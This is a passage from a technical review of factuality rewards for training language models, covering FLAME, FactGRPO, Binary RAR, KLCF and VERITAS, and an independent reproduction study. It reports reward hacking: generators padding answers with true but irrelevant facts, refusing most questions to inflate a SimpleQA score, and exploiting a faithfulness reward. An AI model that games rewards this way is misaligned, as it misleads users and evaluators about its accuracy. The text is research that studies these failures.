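| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, with retrieved passages in the prompt | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating its own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating answers written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own answers, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring answers written with retrieval to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

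The answers written with retrieval were much more accurate, yet training on them made the generator less accurate. Lin and colleagues think this is because those answers contain facts the generator hasn't learned. It learns to write that kind of detail without having the facts, and invents details when it answers without the passages. In the last row, the preferred and rejected answers may also have differed in style, which DPO would learn too. Ranking the generator's own answers avoids both problems.

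The full method, FLAME, used Llama 2 70B and two rewards. The model rated how well a response followed its instruction, from 1 to 5, and a verifier computed the share of the response's facts that ten Wikipedia passages supported. The model also decided which instructions needed factual answers, which excluded, for example, a request for a story about a pig who goes to the Moon. Lin and colleagues then made one set of DPO pairs from each reward. They dropped factuality pairs whose responses differed by more than half a point on instruction-following, so that training for factuality would not make the model worse at following instructions.

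| Preference pairs used in DPO | Win rate | Precision, biographies | Precision, other factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 50.0% | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Both, after imitating its own factual answers | 51.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

The win rate compares each generator's responses to general instructions with those of the generator in the first row. Using only one reward hurt the other objective, while using both improved precision without lowering the win rate.

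Lin and colleagues also tried adding the rewards together before choosing pairs:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{instruction}}(x,y) + 5\,R_{\text{fact}}(x,y)$$

The weight of 5 makes up for the difference in scale between the rating and the fraction of supported facts. A response rated 4 with 60% of its facts supported scores 7, and one rated 3.5 with 80% supported scores 7.5. The combined score gave a win rate of 50.1% and a precision of 45.1% on biographies, almost the same as using separate pairs. Adding a factual signal therefore mattered more than keeping it separate. The signal helped even though the verifier was crude. When the verifier ranked responses by their number of errors, the rank correlation with human annotators was only 0.34.

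### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

FLAME checked a fixed set of responses once, but reinforcement learning needs a check for every new response, which is impractical if each check takes minutes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut VeriScore's average time per response from two minutes to under five seconds. They ran extraction, search and verification in parallel, with eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 GPUs.

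They wanted to correct a side effect of training models to reason. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had an average factual precision of 44.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglects factuality. Their reward for factual questions has three terms:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda\ln(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

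The first term of the reward is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The third is a bonus of $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than the starting model's. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

Take again the response with 16 supported claims out of 20 and the one with four out of four, and leave out the third term:

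| Reward | 16 of 20 supported | 4 of 4 supported |
|---|---|---|
| $S/(T+1)$ | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| $S/(T+1) + 0.01\ln(1+S)$ | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| $S/(T+1) + 0.1\ln(1+S)$ | 1.05 | 0.96 |

The longer response scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.03, despite its four unsupported claims. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a relevance bonus of 0.1 for the short answer alone would raise its score to 1.06, just enough to rank it first again.

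#### Hacking a factuality reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first by imitation on about 3,000 prompts and then with GRPO on 4,000 more. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o judging the win rate against the starting model:

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
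| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In the researchers' main result, the hallucination rate (the share of claims without support) fell by 23.1 percentage points, from 55.0% to 31.9%. The reward in that run covered only precision and relevance, without the detail term, but the generator still produced 23% more supported claims than the starting model.

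Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone can lead to short, cautious answers. In this comparison, however, the number of supported claims rose and the answers became less relevant. The extra 1 in the denominator may have encouraged length a little, since an error-free answer scores 0.80 with four claims and 0.95 with 20. In an early experiment, a generator was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then recited many correct facts about immigration law. The detail term made this problem worse, giving the highest precision and the lowest win rate in the table, because general statements are easy to verify and easy to add.

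Switching from DPO to GRPO with a precision reward raised the win rate by about six points. Adding the relevance term raised it another 11 points but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Much of the improvement in quality therefore came from a judge's preference, a signal that fact-checking can't provide. VeriScore provided both the reward and the final measurement, though with different underlying models, and nobody checked the claims by hand.

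### Penalising contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) gives a response 0 if any part of it contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. If the documents contradict any of the four unsupported claims in the earlier example, the long response gets 0 and the short one gets 1. If the documents don't address any of the four, both responses get 1, whereas VeriScore would still give the long one a lower score.

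The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole response at once against eight relevant excerpts, without splitting it into claims. The researchers collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance, so training needs no live searches. Checking is two to four times faster than with VeriScore, but the verifier can miss errors that the stored pages don't cover.

An answer of "I don't know" also gets a reward of 1, because it contradicts nothing. A generator could get a perfect reward by never answering, so the KL penalty has to prevent this. Under that penalty, the optimal generator multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor. In theory, a binary reward therefore leaves the relative probabilities of acceptable answers unchanged, while a graded score favours whatever style scores slightly higher. In practice, the penalty has to be strong enough. In one test,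 a coefficient of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative responses, and 0.003 prevented this.

#### Comparing a judge with two verifiers

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO and three different rewards. One was a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, without documents. The others were VeriScore and Binary RAR. This is the most direct comparison of learned scoring and verification among the experiments described here. The middle columns give the share of claims that were wrong in long answers, and the share of short questions answered wrongly when the generator could say "I don't know":

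| Model and reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Language model judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
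| Language model judge | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

Training on the judge's ratings made long answers less accurate for both models, while training with either verifier made them much more accurate. In one example that suggests why, correcting a factual error in a response raised the judge's score by only 0.1. But the judge rated general quality, so the experiment doesn't show how a reward model trained specifically on correctness ratings would have performed.

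Binary RAR reduced errors more than VeriScore and did less harm to general quality. With Qwen3-8B, the score on AlpacaEval, which measures the quality of open-ended answers, fell by 12.5 points under VeriScore and by 0.8 under Binary RAR. Mathematics and coding scores changed little under either. The experiment favoured Binary RAR in two ways. The VeriScore baseline appears to have lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found necessary, and their own run without it also lost quality. Training also stopped when the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, so the tests used to grade the generators had also helped to choose them.

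#### What the generator learned

Binary RAR mostly taught the generator to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about less familiar subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%, and the generator declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the generator had neither learned nor forgotten many facts.

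The researchers also tested alternative rewards and found that combining a binary score with a judgement of the whole response worked best. When the same verifier instead rated factuality from 0 to 10, the generator exploited the verifier's stylistic biases, even though the verifier had the same kind of documents. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict led to correct but less relevant statements. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 also reduced quality, so a binary score was not enough on its own.

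### Replacing retrieval with a trained truthfulness model

Searching for evidence is slow, so *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does all of it before reinforcement learning begins. Its method, KLCF, samples eight answers to each question from the base model, extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist for the question. KLCF also trains a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims to predict whether a claim is true.

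During training, a language model compares each new response with the checklist and labels every item as consistent, contradictory or missing. This gives two rewards:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_{\text{con}}}{N_{\text{con}}+N_{\text{contra}}+N_{\text{miss}}}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_{\text{con}}}{N_{\text{con}}+N_{\text{contra}}}$$

If a response agrees with six of ten checklist items, contradicts two and leaves out two, its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 0.75. A third reward is the average truthfulness score of all the response's claims, including those not on the checklist. The total reward is a weighted sum of these three and smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

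The truthfulness model is again a learned correctness score that sees no evidence. It differs from HelpSteer2's in what it learned from, since its labels came from checking individual claims against Wikipedia, and annotators' impressions of whole responses played no part. Li, Wang and colleagues measured its effect on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Factual rewards | FActScore | Recall, LongWiki | Precision, LongWiki | Win rate, LongFact |
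|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

Using the truthfulness score alone produced accurate but sparse answers, as a precision reward also tends to do. Adding the checklist restored coverage but lowered precision somewhat. The very high win rates are less impressive than they look because they were measured against a base model that had never been fine-tuned to answer questions.

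In another comparison, which started from a fine-tuned version of the model, a reward based on FActScore with live retrieval gave a higher FActScore than KLCF (57.6% against 55.7%) but much lower recall on LongWiki (0.472 against 0.663). Adding the number of claims to the FActScore reward raised its recall to 0.616. Most of KLCF's advantage in recall therefore seems to come from rewarding coverage, which a retrieval-based reward can also do.

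The clearer benefit of KLCF is speed. Computing its reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. Preparing the checklists and the reward model took 20 hours, but the faster steps would save that much time after about 80 steps. The tradeoff is that KLCF can only encourage facts that the base model produced at least once in eight attempts, and it cannot look up a new claim that the truthfulness model misjudges.

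### Checking a search agent against its own documents

Some generators run searches themselves before they answer. For short questions with a known answer, the primary reward can simply be an exact match. But an agent can reach the right answer by luck or from memory while ignoring the documents it found. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, therefore reward faithfulness as well. Their method, VERITAS, uses

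$$R = R_{\text{match}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{documents}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The second term measures whether the agent's reasoning properly uses the retrieved documents, and the third measures whether its answer appears in that reasoning. If these scores run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer can receive at most 0.07, so faithful reasoning can't make up for it. A 14-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 24,000 labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computes the second term. It matched a researcher's labels in 91 of 100 cases.

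On seven question-answering benchmarks, the full reward raised average accuracy from 43.1% to 44.5% and faithfulness to the documents from 60.8% to 69.3%. Leaving out the third term worked about as well, with 44.7% accuracy and 69.7% faithfulness. The accuracy gain is small but doesn't depend on a learned judge. The reward model used in training also appears to have graded the trained agents' faithfulness, so that gain depends on the model's judgments.

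Those results come from runs that rewarded only exact matches during the first pass through the data and then phased in the faithfulness reward. When the document reward was present from the start, faithfulness reached 76.6% but accuracy only 43.3%. Zhou, Feng and colleagues call this reward hacking and suspect that the early reward limited the agent's exploration. Weights above 0.05 also reduced accuracy. Even a perfectly faithful agent can be wrong if the document it reasons from is wrong.

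### Adding checks to a preference score

A developer who already has a multi-objective reward model can keep it and add verifiers for what it does badly. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, did this with ArmoRM, the gated model with 19 attributes. Their total reward is

$$R(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is ArmoRM's score and $a_i$ is the score from verifier $i$. A language model reads the prompt and chooses the set of verifiers $A_x$. One writes and runs short programs to test requirements such as a word limit. The other checks facts, but only where two responses disagree, which takes far fewer queries than checking every claim. It identifies the differences, gathers evidence about them and scores each response.

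All the weights are 1, but the verifiers probably have much more influence than ArmoRM, because a verifier's scores for two responses can differ by a whole point and ArmoRM's usually differ by far less. In effect, ArmoRM's score matters mostly when the verifiers rate two responses equally.

With GPT-4o mini running the checks, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons rose from 34.6% for ArmoRM alone to 60.2%. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, it rose from 51.9% to 68.2%. Most of the JudgeBench gain depended on the step-by-step comparison. When GPT-4o mini scored each response for factuality and the researchers added that score to ArmoRM's, accuracy was only 52.9%.

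The evidence in these tests came from GPT-4o mini's memory. Using Google instead lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 68.2% to 60.7%, possibly because the search results contained irrelevant material. The gains therefore support checking specific claims, but not retrieving evidence to check them against.

Peng and colleagues also compared the two rewards in training. Zephyr-7B wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and each reward selected the best and worst for DPO. The hybrid used smaller open models for its checks here:

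| Reward used to choose pairs | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 5.2 |
| ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 6.0 |
| ArmoRM and verifiers | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 6.1 |

Training on ArmoRM's scores made the generator worse at trivia, even though several of its 19 attributes concern correctness, truthfulness or honesty. Adding the verifiers removed that loss and improved the other scores too. With a different set of responses written by various models, the hybrid again did better than ArmoRM alone on TriviaQA (55.1 against 52.5) but slightly worse on TruthfulQA (44.1 against 45.0).

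*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to choose the reward for each prompt. The agent selects a learned reward model from a library or writes a program that checks the answer, and it can download new reward models. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way on a mixture of tasks raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 60.5% to 73.6%, while training with a leading single-score reward model lowered it to 11.3%. But RLAR has no tool that looks up facts, so the rewards for open-ended chat prompts still depend on a learned score.

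## Whether factuality training works under independent tests

Nearly all the results for factuality rewards come from the teams that designed them, and each team used its own base model, prompts, verifier and metric. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues reported the first independent attempt to reproduce five such methods. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, and none reproduced in full. They then applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured the results in the same way. No method made the model substantially more factual.

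### The five methods

Two of the methods are FLAME and the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The other three work as follows.

**FactAlign** labels each response as desirable or undesirable instead of building preference pairs. A response is desirable if its F1@100, measured with SAFE, is above the generator's own average. The KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) loss makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. A second loss term does the same for individual sentences.

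**KnowRL** trains a reasoning model with GRPO on short questions. The reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, plus terms for correct format and factual reasoning. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward for answering, leaving out the extra terms, is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds.

**FAITH** samples several answers to a question and uses their agreement to estimate whether the generator can answer it correctly. It adds this estimate to the prompt, then runs PPO with a reward between −2 and 2 that depends on the estimate. Finally, it uses retrieved documents to correct the answers.

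### Rebuilding each method in its own setting

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in biography precision over standard DPO | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME, win rate against standard DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign retrained, change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL's released model, SimpleQA score | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
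| FAITH without its retrieval step, gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

Amatya and colleagues partly reproduced FLAME's factuality result. They retrained it at its original size of 70 billion parameters, and its biographies had a precision of 54.2%, against 51.6% for standard DPO. But supervised fine-tuning without any DPO already reached 53.9%, so most of FLAME's advantage came from avoiding the loss of precision that standard DPO caused. They did not reproduce the claim that FLAME does not reduce general quality. They had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and its retired GPT-4 judge, which may explain some of the difference from the original results.

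FactAlign's released model beat its base model by 2.7 points of F1@100 on 190 prompts, with 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones. When the researchers used the method to train a smaller model, that model got worse. But they had left out the general preference data that the original recipe mixes in, and they think the published gain depended on it.

KnowRL's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, reproduced, but it rose because the generator refused more questions, and the metric ignores refusals. On 500 questions, the share of refusals rose from 10% to 93% and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two, so the score went from 2.0% (nine of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (two of 35). Four of the researchers' own training runs also ended with the generator refusing almost everything, as one would expect from the way the reward is calculated. A run with the paper's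 learning rate and an initial stage of imitation avoided this.

FAITH's generator never learned to refuse questions, although the method had marked 17% to 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown to the generator. Precision improved slightly, and on only two of the four datasets.

Amatya and colleagues contacted all five teams about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time the study appeared. They supplied the missing data for the retrieval step and confirmed that they had lost its configuration for Llama 3.

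### All five methods on one generator

For the common benchmark, the researchers trained every method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then tested it on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, 495 requests for biographies and 253 other factual instructions, called Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore the long ones. A language model also marked which claims were relevant to the prompt, and the last two columns count only those:

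| Generator | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, correct | Biography precision | Biography F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

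Only two improvements in the benchmark were statistically significant. One was in FAITH's biography precision, and it is an artefact of very short answers. FAITH was trained on short answers to quiz-like questions, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to three. Answers that short are useless as biographies, as the F1 score shows.

FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20 on biographies depends on the choice of $K$, the number of supported claims needed for full recall. The researchers set $K$ to 20, the median number of claims in an earlier set of responses. Adding the responses from FactGRPO's final run to that set raises the median to 23, and at $K = 23$ the gain is no longer significant.

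The SimpleQA columns also show an increase in wrong answers that accuracy alone does not reveal. The untrained generator declined to answer 81% of the questions. After FactGRPO, it declined 41% and gave 18 more correct answers and 380 more wrong ones per thousand questions. The generator already behaved this way after the supervised stage that precedes reinforcement learning, so the reward was not the cause.

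### What the rewards paid for

FactGRPO's reward still allowed the padding that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had seen in an early experiment. When asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the generator replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil and listed some famous ones. The response scored 0.93 on the factuality term and zero on the relevance term, which is worth at most 0.1. If the generator had stopped after admitting ignorance and VeriScore had found no claims, the factuality term would have been zero. The reward therefore encourages padding when the generator knows little about the subject.

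Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. In their data, the average reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, so a generator could score higher by adding them. The data don't show that this training run taught the generator to do so. Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the range for methods that write long answers. They made up about 11% of its supported claims in biographies, compared with 12% for the untrained generator. On Alpaca-Fact, the share rose from 20% to 25% after training. Longer runs provide better evidence of exploitation. In such runs, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the VeriScore reward led to irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements.

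KnowRL's reward failed on long answers because the generator never produced the tags that the format term checks for, and the factuality term looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which open-ended questions don't provide. That left only the term for a correct or incorrect verdict. KnowRL's biographies contained more claims than the untrained generator's, and a smaller share of those claims were supported.

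The researchers also scored each generator's responses with every method's reward. The untrained generator's responses ranked higher on FLAME's own reward than those of the generator trained with FLAME. This could mean that the training was too weak to raise the reward, rather than that the reward measures the wrong thing.

### How reliable the measurements are

Several choices in the evaluation changed the scores by more than most of the training methods did:

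| Change in the measurement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Counting only relevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia instead of web search | Biography precision falls by about 20 points |
| Raising $K$ from 5 to 29 | The untrained generator's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Leaving out responses that contain no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |
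| Using an open model to grade short answers | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels change |

The first two rows exclude FAITH, which wrote almost no claims. Changing the evidence source changed the ranking as well as the scores. FactGRPO's biographies were slightly less precise than the untrained generator's when checked with web search, but significantly more precise when checked with Wikipedia. So the conclusion that FactGRPO didn't improve precision holds only with web search.

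Extracting claims also adds noise. When VeriScore processed the same responses twice, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. It also counts repetitions, so a response can earn credit twice for saying that someone "was a community leader" if it repeats the claim in slightly different words. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) cites earlier findings that such scores depend on how the text is split. It also describes CORE, which reduces repetition by selecting unique, informative claims.

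Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already reported the number of supported claims instead of using $K$ in their own evaluation. They argue that one constant for a whole dataset doesn't reflect how many claims a complete answer needs.

#### An audit by hand

Two of the study's authors checked 300 claims against the retrieved web evidence without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with each other on whether the evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so the measured precision is more likely to be too low than too high. The annotators also agreed with the relevance filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the filter probably exaggerates how much of the text is irrelevant.

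This asymmetry also matters for training. The untrained generator made 27.6 claims per biography, and VeriScore accepted 12.0 of them. If the audit's rates applied to all these claims, about 11.6 of the accepted ones and 5.5 of the rejected ones would be supported. VeriScore would then accept 68% of supported claims and 3% of unsupported ones. This estimate is rough because the sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the rates exclude the harder cases on which the annotators disagreed. But it suggests that a VeriScore reward would seldom credit unsupported claims and would often fail to credit supported ones.

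The verifier's misses of supported claims are probably not random, because well-known facts and general statements are easier to verify. Purely random misses would weaken the training signal but still leave it favoring accurate responses. Under GRPO, an obscure subject lowers the scores of all responses together, but a vague response can still beat a specific and accurate one. Training could then raise measured precision by changing what the generator talks about, without making it less likely to state a falsehood about any given subject.

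Binary RAR avoids part of this problem by penalising only contradictions, but it therefore also lets through invented details that the documents don't mention.

### How far the negative result reaches

The common benchmark is a weak test of what these rewards could do with full training. Amatya and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (small sets of added parameters) and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained each method once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and its average reward barely rose. The researchers say this run shows what a tenth of the training achieves and doesn't settle whether the method works.

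Adding DPO or reinforcement learning to the supervised stages also made no significant difference. Accuracy on the short questions changed by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on the long answers changed by less than three points. The benchmark therefore mostly measured the effect of the supervised data. That data was unsuitable for FLAME. The method's central idea is that a generator should imitate its own answers, but here Llama 3.1 8B imitated answers written by Llama 2 70B.

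The study is stronger evidence against the claim that these methods work reliably with modest resources. It also shows that KnowRL's published score could rise while the number of correct answers fell, which is a flaw in the metric regardless of training length.

### Reruns by teams with rival methods

Other teams have rerun some of these methods as baselines for their own. These teams have less reason to tune a baseline well, so a poor result is only weak evidence against the method.

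#### Calibration-aware generation

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) reran the VeriScore reward and Binary RAR on five models. Their own method, calibration-aware generation, teaches a reasoning model to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to keep only reliable content in its answer. To make the training data, they use VeriScore to check the claims in each step, and they count a step as reliable if a large enough share of its claims are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer to remove what came from unreliable steps. The model learns to imitate the labels and the shorter answer.

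The table gives precision and recall, averaged over five benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 | 55.5 / 73.4 | 54.9 / 73.2 | 64.1 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 | 60.3 / 78.0 | 62.7 / 76.2 | 70.8 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 | 64.9 / 81.1 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 72.5 / 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 / 63.2 | 54.4 / 73.5 | 54.6 / 74.8 | 65.3 / 69.2 |
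| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 / 67.7 | 63.0 / 80.6 | 62.6 / 81.0 | 70.4 / 79.0 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the VeriScore reward raised the average F1 score from 61.5 to 68.0, almost entirely by improving recall. The generator made more supported claims, but the share of its claims that were supported barely changed. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reported that precision rose by more than 20 points for the same model family. On the two smaller Qwen models, the VeriScore reward had almost no effect on precision and slightly lowered recall.

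Calibration-aware generation raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points on every model. It lowered recall on the three Qwen models and raised it on the two Llama models. Luo and colleagues had a stake in this result, and they used VeriScore both to produce their training labels and to grade the outcome. If the verifier rejected many supported claims, training on its labels would lead the generator to omit those claims too, and the omissions would then improve its score.

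Their reruns also conflict with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues, who tested the same two rewards on the same Qwen3-8B model. The biography results differ most:

| Biography precision, Qwen3-8B | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 23.8% | 48.3% | 54.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | 30.7% | 29.7% | 29.6% |

The two teams extracted and checked claims with different models, but that alone can hardly explain the difference between a gain of 25 or 30 points and a small loss. Differences in training are a likelier cause. Luo and colleagues give the formulas for the two rewards but not the number of training steps or the KL coefficient. Chen, Asai and colleagues had found that a threefold change in that coefficient could decide whether Binary RAR worked. Their VeriScore result is somewhat more credible because it favours a reward that competed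 with their own. They also tried DPO on pairs chosen by VeriScore, an approach close to FLAME's, and the share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4%.

#### FLAME's supervised stage

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested FLAME's first stage without the DPO that follows. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 prompts, once with human answers and once with the model's own answers to the factual prompts. The two versions had the same FActScore of 74.4 on WildHallu, a test covering 500 varied subjects, and scored 34.1 and 33.4 on biographies. Training the model on its own answers therefore didn't make it more factual. One likely reason is that those answers already contained errors.

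Their own method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answers and removes claims that the base model can't recall. For each claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if the model answers at least two of the questions correctly and contradicts the claim on no more than two. This raised the biography score from 34.1 to 76.4, but the metric counts a refusal as fully supported, and the generator refused 252 of 500 requests, which alone contributes 50 points. In the biographies it did write, 56.2% of claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the total number of supported claims fell by half.

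Becker and colleagues also tested the premise behind FLAME more directly. They kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only the share of factual claims that the model already knew. When all the training claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Training on unfamiliar facts does seem to encourage invention, even though FLAME's way of avoiding them failed here. But the generator trained only on known claims refused 214 of the 500 biographies, while the other two refused 13 and 4, so part of its higher precision came from skipping people it knew little about.
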